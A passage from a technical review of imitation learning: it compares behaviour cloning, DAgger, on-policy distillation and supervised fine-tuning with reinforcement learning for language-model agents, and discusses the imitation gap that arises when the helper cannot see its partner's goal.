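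In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a version of this on a simulated robot that picks up a table leg, inserts it and screws it in. They started from policies trained on 200 demonstrations. After each batch of trials, they marked the moment each failed attempt went wrong, reset the simulation to that moment, and recorded the expert's correction. They did this for three rounds of 40 corrections each. Because the marking was laborious, they tested only five settings for how long the robot acts between observations, far fewer than in their other experiments.

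The corrections mostly fixed basic slips, such as missed insertions. They didn't stop the robot from repeatedly lining up the leg without ever picking it up or inserting it. This happened with policies that copied a scripted expert with a memory. The script sometimes paused or realigned the leg a set number of times before going on, but the policy received only the last two frames, in which a third attempt at alignment looks just like the first. The corrections came from the same kind of expert, so they contained the same ambiguity.

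Giving the policy more frames helped. With 1,000 demonstrations, policies that saw the last 12 to 20 frames succeeded in 93.2% of trials, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy, and they reacted to new observations more often. The difference in success is small, but it fits the explanation that labels on the learner's own states can't make up for information missing from its input.

### Experts who make mistakes

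The comparison so far assumes the learner is trying to match the expert as recorded. But experts sometimes make mistakes, and we usually want the learner to copy what they meant to do. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model this with a clean expert π* that the learner has to match but never sees directly. At each step, the visible expert follows π* with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution.

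In a recorded trajectory, the expert's mistake affects the steps that follow. If the expert has a chance η = 0.1 of drawing from the noise at each step, it gets through 100 steps without doing so only about once in 38,000 episodes, so almost no recording is free of noise from start to finish. When the expert instead answers questions about the learner's episode, each answer has its own chance of being right. A wrong answer at step 10 doesn't affect the state at step 11, because the learner's action has already determined it.

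To measure the remaining error, Sriraman and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance D between the learner's trajectories and the clean expert's, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For a deterministic expert, the lost reward is at most a constant times R times D. Their Theorem 6 says that a version of log-loss cloning that knows the noise distribution achieves, with probability at least 1 − δ,

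$$D\;\lesssim\;(1+\eta\kappa)\,(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where κ is 1 for deterministic policies. The exponent contains only the horizon. An informal version in the paper's introduction puts log|Π|/ε in the exponent too, where ε is the target error, but this looks like a slip, since in the theorem and in the summary table the logarithm multiplies the exponential. A matching lower bound shows that in the worst case no method can avoid exponential growth if it only has recorded trajectories.

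With access to the expert's answers on the learner's own states, an algorithm called NAIL achieves on average

$$D\;\lesssim\;\frac{H}{1-\eta}\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

for any expert, again if it knows the noise. For deterministic experts there is an algorithm that doesn't need to know the noise, and the number of episodes it requires doesn't depend on H at all. It does need the right answer to be more likely than any particular wrong one. If the noise never gives any one action a probability above ρ, the right answer leads by at least 1 − η(1 + ρ), and the number of episodes grows with one over the square of this margin.

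The next table gives the number of episodes needed to reduce D to 0.1 when η is 0.1. The entries leave out constants, the term in δ, and a factor of log|Π|. The last column assumes five possible actions and evenly spread noise, so ρ is 0.2.

| Steps per episode | Recorded trajectories, deterministic policies | Questions, any expert | Questions, deterministic expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,600 | 310,000 | 13 |
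| 100 | 510,000 | 1.2 million | 13 |
| 200 | 19 billion | 4.9 million | 13 |

The general guarantee for asking questions grows polynomially, but it is still worse than the guarantee for recordings until episodes reach about 110 steps. Beyond that, the guarantee for recordings quickly becomes useless. If the expert is deterministic, asking questions has the better guarantee at every length in the table, by a factor of 200 even at 50 steps.

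Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on small language models. In the first task, a model adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes down each running total. The researchers gave each of the teacher's digits a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and made every digit after the first wrong one random. Only about 3 in 1,000 recorded sums contained no errors. Models trained on these recordings by behaviour cloning learned nothing, although it had been the fastest method when the teacher made no errors.

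More surprisingly, the standard way of training on the learner's own outputs failed as well. It samples each digit from the student's probabilities, so the student often makes a mistake early, and in this experiment the teacher's feedback after a mistake is random. Two practical variants of NAIL, which always choose the student's most probable digit, reached perfect accuracy. A little randomness in the student's digits did no harm, but more of it made learning much worse. So the benefit of asking the teacher about the learner's states depends on whether the teacher's feedback there is still useful.

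The effect of noise on cloning was also more complicated than the theorem suggests. In some easier settings, with shorter sums or fewer errors, cloning learned better from slightly noisy recordings than from clean ones, probably because the noisy ones included some unusual states.

The second task was GSM-8K, a set of school-level word problems. A student model that solved 9% of them learned from a larger one that solved 60%. With this teacher, every method that used the student's own answers clearly beat cloning, and the best reached about 40%. Sriraman and colleagues then raised the randomness of the teacher's outputs until it solved none. Cloning and the standard methods scored zero. The researchers write in the main text that only one NAIL variant remained effective, but in the appendix both variants end above the student's original 9%, so the evidence for the second is unclear.

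These experiments are small, and the first one used a deliberately harsh kind of noise. They show that the predicted failure can occur, but they don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary training data.

### A model as the labeller

The methods in these experiments belong to a family called on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model takes the place of DAgger's human expert. The student writes a complete answer to a prompt. The teacher then computes, for each token (a word or part of a word), how probable it would have been given everything the student had written up to that point. In the most common version, which Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, describe along with two others, the loss for an answer y to a prompt x is

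$$\sum_{t}\big[\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that token adds 3.9 to the loss. If both give it 0.5, it adds nothing. The loss averaged over the student's own answers is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. This version scores only the token the student chose and doesn't show which token would have been better. Other versions compare the probabilities of many or all possible tokens, which also shows which ones the teacher rates higher, but they use more memory.

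The saving in human labour is large. The GSM-8K runs used 400,000 prompts with answers of up to 1,024 tokens, so there could be up to 410 million labels, one per token. A person who spent five seconds on each label would need about 570,000 hours. Sriraman and colleagues report that each run using the student's answers took roughly 24 hours on GPUs and each cloning run took about 3, though they attribute much of this difference to an inefficient set-up.

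Developers have adopted the method quickly. Li and colleagues list the Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 model families among its users. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reported matching RL on reasoning benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, reproducing an earlier result from the Qwen3 team. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports a score of 70% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, for 1,800 GPU-hours. The article's headline gives a thirtyfold saving but its text gives about tenfold, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

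A later method computes the teacher's probabilities in advance, so the teacher doesn't have to run during training. According to LabIndex's *Lightning OPD*, this is four times faster than the standard method and brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 69.9% on the same competition in 30 GPU-hours. The method works properly only if the same teacher also wrote the examples for the earlier round of supervised fine-tuning. All these figures describe training the student once a teacher is already available.

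### Where the teacher comes from

A stronger teacher doesn't always improve the student. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through RL and trained it with a 7-billion-parameter teacher that scored slightly higher. The student fell back to about its level before RL. Training it with its own earlier version, a much weaker teacher, had almost the same effect. The larger teacher had come from the same training process as that earlier version, and the two apparently assigned high probability to much the same tokens in the student's answers. Teachers that had gone through additional RL produced much larger gains. So although the teachers' labels were easy to obtain, they did not remove the need for RL, which had produced the new ability behind them in these experiments.

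Lambert's *Lecture 7* describes a similar threshold for language models. Training on model-generated data worked only once models about as capable as GPT-4 existed, because earlier models were too unreliable to write or supervise the data. A developer whose model is already the best available at some task has no better model to ask.

Even a good teacher's scores can become less reliable as an answer gets longer. Li and colleagues found this decline, and also found that instability in training begins at late tokens and spreads to earlier ones. One likely reason is that the teacher is scoring text it would never have written, so by the end the text may be as unfamiliar to the teacher as to the student. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) make it a central question for the field whether guidance stays reliable as the student changes.

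A new environment makes the same problem worse. If the switch in the door grid moves to the other side of the helper, a planning program that knows the new layout can label every state correctly with very little computation. A teacher that only learned to walk right can label the states just as quickly, but its labels will be wrong. The theorems about noisy experts don't cover this case, because they assume a mostly correct expert that makes occasional errors. If the teacher gives the same wrong answer every time, the margin in favour of the right answer is negative, and repeated queries reinforce the mistake.

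A partial solution is to give the teacher information that the student lacks. Li and colleagues cite recent work in which the same model serves as the teacher when it has this extra information and as the student when it doesn't. In the door grid, a teacher that is given the partner's goal, the pear, could label the moves of a student that has to infer the goal from the partner's path. This removes the need for a more capable model, but somebody still has to find out what the partner wants and where the switches are in each new grid used to train the helper.

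## Fine-tuning language models on demonstrated answers and actions

Language models write one token at a time, so each written answer is a demonstration in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these answers is behaviour cloning with the log loss. AI companies have used it to turn text predictors into chat assistants and, more recently, into agents, which act by giving commands to websites, databases and other software. To train an agent, engineers also have to decide which parts of a recorded demonstration the model should learn to reproduce, and when two different actions count as the same.

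### Which tokens carry the loss

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to send an order to a new address. A recording of a good agent handling this request contains the shop's instructions, the customer's message, the agent's reasoning, its command to look up the order, the database's reply, a second command that changes the address, and a closing message to the customer. The training program joins all of this into one sequence of tokens. The model reads the whole sequence, but in standard SFT the program computes the loss only on the tokens the agent wrote and masks the rest, because a deployed agent never has to write the customer's messages or the database's replies.

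Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, write the loss in a form that covers both this practice and an alternative. If A is the set of positions holding the agent's tokens and O the set holding the environment's replies, the loss on a sequence y is

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda=-\frac{\sum_{i\in A}\log p(y_i\mid y_{<i})+\lambda\sum_{i\in O}\log p(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{|A|+\lambda|O|}$$

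Setting λ to 0 gives standard SFT. The initial instructions carry no loss at any value of λ. The training set in this study contained 50,000 recordings of an agent working at a computer terminal, with 0.71 billion tokens, or about 14,000 per recording. Around 45% of the tokens were terminal output. With standard SFT, the model therefore has to process about 320 million tokens without learning directly from them.

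The loss is computed token by token, but an agent interacts with its environment in turns, in each of which it reasons, gives a command and waits for a response. Every token counts equally in the loss, so if a turn has 99 tokens of reasoning and one token that names the command, the command gets 1% of the weight, although it alone determines what happens next. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) describe a possible example of this problem in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Their model had to read playing cards from a picture and then do arithmetic with them, and it got worse at reading the cards the longer SFT went on. They suspect this happened because the training answers contained far more tokens of arithmetic than tokens naming cards.

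### When another action would also have worked

The shop's agent can change the address whether it looks up the customer's account or the order first. If the expert happened to look up the order first, SFT makes the agent less likely to start with the account, and a test that compares the agent with the recording marks that choice as wrong.

Researchers use different rules to decide whether two actions are the same. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) treats two actions as the same if they call the same tool with the same arguments, after a program has removed differences of format and order. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule, under which an action is correct only if it matches the reference exactly, though the environments used in the paper also report whether the agent finished the task. Under both rules, a different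 action that works just as well does not count as a match.

The resulting score can be far too low or far too high. Suppose a task has five steps, each with two equally good actions, and the expert picked between them at random. An agent that always completes the task agrees with the expert on half the steps on average and reproduces the whole recording about once in 32 attempts. An agent can also score high and fail completely, like the door-grid policy that matched 92% of the labels but never opened the door. Running each task to the end would show whether the agent succeeds, but this requires a working environment. Mind2Web, a benchmark of website sessions that Chen and Yuille used, consists of fixed recordings, so nobody can check where a different click would have led.

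Process supervision, in which a person or program judges each step the model takes, can avoid this problem. If the model opens the customer's account first, the judge can mark that step as good even if the expert did something else. But the model can't learn from a bad mark what to do instead, as it can from a ground-truth action, and as training changes the model's behavior, the judge has to mark the new steps.

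### Style and ability

A model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. Researchers first addressed this by fine-tuning models on written demonstrations. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on good answers that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. They then had contractors rank the model's answers, and used RL to make highly ranked answers more likely. People preferred the final model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 even when InstructGPT was over a hundred times smaller, though this was partly due to the RL stage.

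*LIMA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RL. Chu and colleagues interpret the result to mean that SFT acts as a "format teacher" that gets the model to answer in the desired form, while the ability comes from pretraining. The same year, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on ChatGPT's answers and found that the copies picked up its style much more than its knowledge. Human raters at first found the copies competitive with ChatGPT, but on tests of specific abilities the copies improved little or not at all unless the training answers covered those abilities closely.

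Later work also found that SFT helps a model learn the answer format. When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT and applied RL directly to Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the scoring program couldn't extract an answer, and every run failed.

Later evidence on ability is more favourable to imitation. *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) trained very small models, with 5 to 50 million parameters, on recordings of larger models at work. The small models started from random parameters, so everything they could do after this stage came from the demonstrations. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a request, the largest completed 58% of tasks by imitation alone, compared with 70% for the 7-billion-parameter expert. This is consistent with the 2023 result, because the 42,579 recorded decisions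 thoroughly covered one kind of task and the test used that same kind, while the examples used to train the copies of ChatGPT were spread over everything people ask a chatbot.

In SFT, as in on-policy distillation, a stronger teacher isn't always a better one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, by RL on a set of mathematics problems. They trained other versions by SFT on a single correct solution per problem, taken either from a stronger 14-billion-parameter model or from the RL-trained version. With either source, the SFT version came close to the RL-trained version on mathematics. On twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning, both SFT versions fell short of the RL-trained version, but the one trained on its solutions did better than the one trained on the stronger model's. Training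 on a mixture of 70% of the RL-trained version's solutions and 30% of the stronger model's worked better still.

Format probably explains part of these gaps too. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that usually offers ten options, the model trained on the stronger teacher's solutions scored 1.1%. Random guessing would have scored about 10%, so many of the model's answers were probably in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. The original model scored 9.2% and the RL-trained one 45.7%. MMLU-Pro accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that RL added to the average, if all twelve tests are weighted equally.

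### New rules for a familiar game

Chu and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of SFT and RL on unseen tasks. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. In one task, the model had to combine four playing cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed written directions through city streets. In training it answered with compass directions, such as "north", but the test required relative ones, such as "left". In both tasks, the prompt stated the rules every time.

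Two more tests kept the rules the same but changed what the model saw. After training on black cards, it was tested on red ones, and after training in New York, it was tested in cities around the world. The figures in the table are percentages. In the two rows on new direction words, they are the percentage of individual steps the model got right.

| Test | After first SFT | After more SFT | After RL |
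|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction words, scenes as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New direction words, scenes as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| New card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

In every row, more SFT hurt performance and RL improved it. But RL's gains on new card values were only about three points, and the model still failed on about 85% of hands. The percentages for new cities are all multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests that the test had only about 18 routes. During RL, a checking program also reported whether the model's answer was right, and the model could try again. On the text version of the card game, RL with up to ten tries raised success under the new values by 6 points, compared with only half a point for RL with a single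 try.

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is also suspicious because a model that had forgotten how to navigate and chose at random between left and right would score higher than 1.3%. More likely, the model could still navigate but kept answering "north".

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For Sokoban, they trained models on 3,981 pairs of positions and correct moves, always with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". They then changed the prompt so that the commands were the numbers 1 to 4. As SFT went on, success on the changed version rose briefly and then dropped to almost zero. They also built a version whose prompt asked for numbers but whose program accepted only the original words. The models did nearly as well there as on the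 original puzzle, which showed that they could still solve it but had learned to ignore the prompt's command names, which never changed in training.

To fix this, Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words in each training example and explained those words in the prompt. Success with unseen command names rose sharply, and success in the fake version collapsed, as it should for a model that follows its instructions. Varying the commands was not enough for larger grids and extra boxes, where models trained on moves alone did badly and models trained on moves with written reasoning did much better. According to Lin and colleagues, combining varied prompts with written reasoning let SFT match or beat RL on these two tasks.

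This is good evidence that SFT need not produce rigid models. It is weaker evidence that models trained with SFT can handle unexpected instructions, because the random command words in training varied the same thing the test did. A developer who doesn't know how users' instructions will differ from the training data can't choose what to vary as precisely.

### Which examples to copy

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, attribute RL's advantage to the examples it learns from. In GRPO, a common form of RL for language models, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, eight in this study. The size of the update for an answer with reward r depends on its advantage,

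$$A=\frac{r-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the numerator is zero for every answer and the model learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO therefore skips prompts that are currently too easy or too hard for the model, while SFT trains on all of them.

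Lu and colleagues labeled examples easy, medium or hard according to whether the model got them right in all, some or none of eight tries, and then ran SFT separately on equal numbers of each. In a task that involved naming the object in an image, training a 7-billion-parameter model on hard examples raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it by 14.1 points on drawings and other artistic renditions. Medium examples raised accuracy by 7.3 points on photographs and 1.4 on renditions, and easy ones raised it by 1.0 and 2.0. A 3-billion-parameter model lost 9.3 points on renditions after training on hard examples and 1.4 after training on medium ones. Lu and colleagues report that SFT without the hard examples carried over to new kinds of images better than RL did.

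In this experiment, leaving out the hard examples, those the model never gets right by itself, barely hurt performance even on ordinary photographs. That may not hold for an agent that has to learn a long procedure. RL has nothing to reward on such examples, so demonstrations should be most useful there.

Hou and colleagues point to a simpler difference, the amount of data. RL had generated eight solutions to each mathematics problem, while the SFT dataset had only one. They therefore built larger SFT datasets from the same problems. An SFT model trained on about 39,000 solutions, as many as the correct ones RL had produced, came close to the RL model on the twelve other reasoning tests. With 138,000 solutions, as many as RL had produced in total, SFT did about as well as RL. Some 98,000 of the 138,000 had wrong final answers but may still have contained useful steps. Hou and colleagues think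 the larger datasets helped because they included more of the rarer solution methods.

In Hou and colleagues' most successful version, SFT overtook RL, but 90% of its data came from the model that RL had already trained. The written reasoning in Lin and colleagues' study also came from a model that had first been trained with RL on each task. Both studies show that the SFT loss doesn't by itself prevent a model from generalising, but their demonstrations depended on RL, as did the best teachers in on-policy distillation. Hou and colleagues also tested only written questions, where the model never has to deal with an environment's response to its actions.

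### From one environment to another

In March 2026, Xi and colleagues measured how well RL in one interactive environment carries over to others. They trained a model in one of five environments and tested it in all five. The environments were WebShop; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, a crafting game; ALFWorld, a simulated household; and BabyAI, a grid world with written commands.

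RL generalised very well within an environment. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on easy WebShop tasks improved from 17.4% to 77.5% on the hard ones. The next table gives the same model's average scores, in per cent, after training on all the tasks of a single environment.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
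| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training improved scores by an average of 41 points in the environment where it took place and 3.4 points in the others, so less than a tenth of the improvement carried over. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 51 and 3.3 points.

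The individual results behind these averages vary widely. Practice with a search engine raised the agent's WebShop score by 18 points, because the agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Practice in BabyAI lowered the WebShop score by 18 points. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to rely on the list. SFT models failed similarly in Sokoban by relying on a fixed prompt, but here the failure came from RL.

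Training in several environments, one after another, worked better. A model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5% on TextCraft and kept 86.3% on WebShop. But developers can only do this for environments available in advance.

Xi and colleagues didn't train any models with SFT, so their results can't show whether SFT or RL carries over better. Zhang and colleagues provide a partial comparison. After SFT on terminal sessions, a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on an unfamiliar set of code-editing tasks fell from 3.0% to 1.4%, while an 8-billion-parameter model's rose from 2.4% to 3.9%. RL on further terminal tasks then raised these rates to 9.7% and 12.7%. These results favour RL, but the RL stage also used 2,392 new tasks and much more computation.

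### More from the same trajectories

Expert trajectories are expensive, and standard SFT uses only part of the information in them. Several recent methods are designed to use more of it without adding a reward.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience*, from 2025, has the agent try its own actions in the states that the expert visited and records what the environment does next. The agent then learns either by predicting the results of its actions or from written explanations of why the expert's action was better, given what followed from the alternatives. Neither method needs anyone to score the results, but both need an environment that can run the alternatives. The researchers reported better results than plain imitation across eight environments.

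Zhang and colleagues propose ActObs, a method that needs no environment. It sets λ to 1 in the loss above, so the model also learns to predict the terminal's responses to the expert's commands. This extra supervision requires no new data because the existing data already includes the responses.

Right after SFT, it made little difference to success on terminal tasks, but the benefits appeared when the researchers applied the same RL procedure to both kinds of model. The table gives success rates in per cent. With 16 attempts, a task counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds.

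| Test after RL | Standard SFT first | ActObs first |
|---|---|---|
| 4B model, terminal tasks, 1 attempt | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 4B model, terminal tasks, 16 attempts | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| 8B model, terminal tasks, 1 attempt | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| 8B model, terminal tasks, 16 attempts | 23.6 | 27.0 |
| 4B model, code editing, 1 attempt | 9.7 | 13.9 |
| 8B model, code editing, 1 attempt | 12.7 | 14.2 |

The larger model became less reliable on a single attempt at a terminal task, but with 16 attempts per task it solved 24 of the 89 tasks instead of 21. For many kinds of help, the single-attempt figures matter more, because an agent that changes a customer's address, for example, doesn't usually get 16 attempts. The reported margins of error cover chance variation between attempts at the same tasks, and some of the differences are not much larger than those margins.

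Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that standard SFT makes a model forget some of what it knew. After standard SFT, the model predicted terminal output less accurately than it had before any fine-tuning. A model that keeps this knowledge also assigns probability to a wider range of commands, so RL has more options to reinforce.

Agentic-DPO uses the student's own likely mistakes. At each state in an expert's recording, the student proposes four actions. The program discards any that it can't parse or that are the same as the expert's, and keeps the one the student considered most probable. Training then makes the expert's action $a^+$ more likely relative to the student's $a^-$, using a loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for learning from pairs of better and worse answers:

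$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi(a^-\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right]\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student after an initial round of SFT. β controls the strength of the push and shrinks for long actions. The loss falls as the student favours the expert's action more strongly than the frozen copy does. Chen and Yuille keep some ordinary SFT in the mixture. They also rewrite the recordings in several formats so that the student doesn't mistake a difference in format for a difference in decision.

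On τ-bench retail, where an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, a 9-billion-parameter model succeeded in 21.7% of tasks after SFT, 23.8% after SFT with the rewritten recordings, and 41.4% after Agentic-DPO. Online RL reached 40.0%, which is about the same given the margins of error. Each training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step with Agentic-DPO and 13.6 times as long with RL. On StableToolBench, which tests calls to software tools, most of the benefit came from the rewritten recordings, which alone raised a 2-billion-parameter model from 57.1% to 83.4%. Agentic-DPO brought it to 90.9%.

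The method never runs the student's proposed action. If the student proposes looking up the account where the expert looked up the order, training treats the account lookup as a mistake and makes it less likely, even though it would have worked. This could become a bigger problem as the student improves, because more of its departures from the recording will be good. The τ-bench result suggests that real mistakes were common enough to outweigh such cases on that benchmark. Chen and Yuille also acknowledge that the student learns only about states the expert visited, as in behaviour cloning.

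### Imitation first, then RL

Many developers now train with SFT first and RL afterwards. One reason is that RL can only reinforce successes that occur. If a model completes a task once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from the other groups. If imitation first raises the success rate to 5%, about a third of the groups contain both successes and failures. At 50%, nearly all of them do. Imitation also teaches the model to write commands that the environment can read. Agentic-DPO, which isn't full RL, scored 0% without its initial round of SFT because none of the model's actions could be parsed. A capable enough starting model may not need SFT first, and Chu and colleagues note that DeepSeek's work on R1 suggests this.

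Training continues with RL because the expert's mistakes and habits limit what a copy can achieve. Sorokin and colleagues measured this with an agent that helps in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The user's request leaves something out, such as where to put an object or how many to bring. The agent can ask up to eight questions before doing the task, and another model answers them from a private description of the task. The expert, a 26-billion-parameter model, completed 67.9% of 134 test tasks. A student with only 5 million parameters learned from 2,612 of the expert's successful episodes until it could solve half of a separate set of validation tasks. After RL, it completed 74.4% of the test tasks, averaged over three random seeds.

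The student's lead over the expert is small, about nine tasks. The student also did much better on the 60 validation tasks (93.3%) than on the test tasks, and both sets came from the same simulated household.

Continuing to imitate the expert during RL had mixed effects. In WebShop, it raised success at the end of training from 50.0% to 67.2%, still below the expert's 70%. In the household tasks, it lowered validation success from 93.3% to 83.3%. Too much imitation before RL can also do lasting damage. Chu and colleagues started RL from a model that SFT had overfitted to the old card values. The model kept applying those values, and RL couldn't restore its performance under the new ones.

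## Copying a helper when the partner reacts

Two people walking towards each other in a narrow corridor can pass if both keep left or both keep right, but they bump into each other if they choose differently. A robot that copies people from a building where everyone keeps left will do well there, but will bump into people in a building where everyone keeps right. It fails in the second building even though every demonstration it copied was correct for the partner in it.

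The theorems on behaviour cloning treat the partner as part of a fixed environment. This assumption holds only while the partner wants what the recorded partners wanted and acts as they did. A helper often can't see what its partner wants, and the helper's actions can change how the partner behaves.

### An expert who never has to ask

Suppose a partner in a workshop wants either a hammer or a screwdriver, each half the time. The helper can fetch a tool straight away or ask first. The right tool scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and asking subtracts 0.1. The expert in the recordings already knows the partner's plan, so it fetches the right tool every time and scores 1.

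The learner sees only the partner and the two tools, and this view is the same in every demonstration. The expert fetches the hammer in half of them and the screwdriver in the other half, so the log loss is lowest when the learner gives each tool a probability of 0.5. It then scores 0.5 on average. Asking first would score 0.9, but the expert never asks, so training drives the probability of asking towards zero. More demonstrations don't help, as with the apple and the pear in the door grid. The loss on this choice settles at 0.69, and the training curve doesn't show that asking would have resolved the uncertainty.

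Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between teacher and student an imitation gap. If f is the function that turns the full state S into what the student observes, they prove that perfect imitation gives

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S)\mid f(S)=o\right]$$

The student averages the teacher's behaviour over all the states that look the same to it. This can be worse than always choosing the most common option. If 70% of partners want the hammer, the student fetches it 70% of the time and is right in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, while a helper that always fetched the hammer would be right in 70%.

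DAgger, which asks the expert what to do in the states the learner itself reaches, solves only part of the problem. When the learner is choosing a tool, the expert still answers "hammer" or "screwdriver". If the learner brings the wrong tool and the partner refuses it, the expert says to fetch the other one, and the learner can see why. The learner will then always deliver the right tool eventually, but it will make an extra trip in half the episodes and still won't ask the partner which tool to bring.

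The averaging can also make a helper search inefficiently. Weihs and colleagues describe an agent in the middle of a line of cells, with a goal at one end. The teacher sees the goal and walks to it, but the student sees only nearby cells. The student should pick a direction and turn back if the goal isn't there. If it averages the teacher's moves instead, it steps left or right at random until it sees an end. When the ends are ten cells away and the student sees one cell ahead, picking a direction takes 19 steps on average and moving at random takes about 91.

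RL after imitation may not repair this. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent faces several doors. One opens with a long code and gives a reward of 1. Of the others, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the best door, so the student learns to open one of the doors without a code at random. With four doors in all, its average reward is −2/3. To do better, it must abandon what it has learned and then find the code by chance, which is harder than starting RL from scratch. The workshop is a milder case, because asking takes only one action, but RL still can't reward a question that the cloned helper almost never asks.

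Weihs and colleagues' own method, ADVISOR, trains an extra policy to imitate the teacher using only what the student sees. The student imitates the teacher where this policy predicts the teacher well, and learns by RL elsewhere. In the workshop, the student would copy how the expert carries a hammer and use trial and error to decide whether to ask. ADVISOR beat pure imitation, pure RL and the usual combinations of the two on a suite of simulated tasks, but it needs a reward, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) needs no rewards during training, but the designer must specify beliefs about the penalty for exploring, so someone still has to foresee that exploration will be useful. In an assistance game, the helper trains while uncertain about the goal, so it can discover that a question is worth asking.

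Another approach changes the teacher. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) trains language-model agents with a teacher that stays close to the choices of a fully informed expert, but only within a set distance of what an expert without the extra information would do. The limit is a compromise, because the more hidden information a teacher uses, the better it performs and the less of its behaviour the student can reproduce. *RAIL* (2026) also adapts the teacher to the student. In the workshop, a simpler fix is to withhold the partner's plan from the expert, who then has to ask, so the recordings contain the question. This only works if whoever makes the recordings knows what the learner won't be able to see.

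According to *RAIL*, the expert's extra knowledge is harmless if the learner's observation already determines how the expert will act. For example, if a partner who wants the hammer always stands beside a box of nails, a learner that sees the nails can copy the expert. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a complete test for whether imitation is possible when the expert and learner observe different things. The test requires a diagram of what causes what in the task, which an engineer has to draw correctly.

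### Clues that come from the help itself

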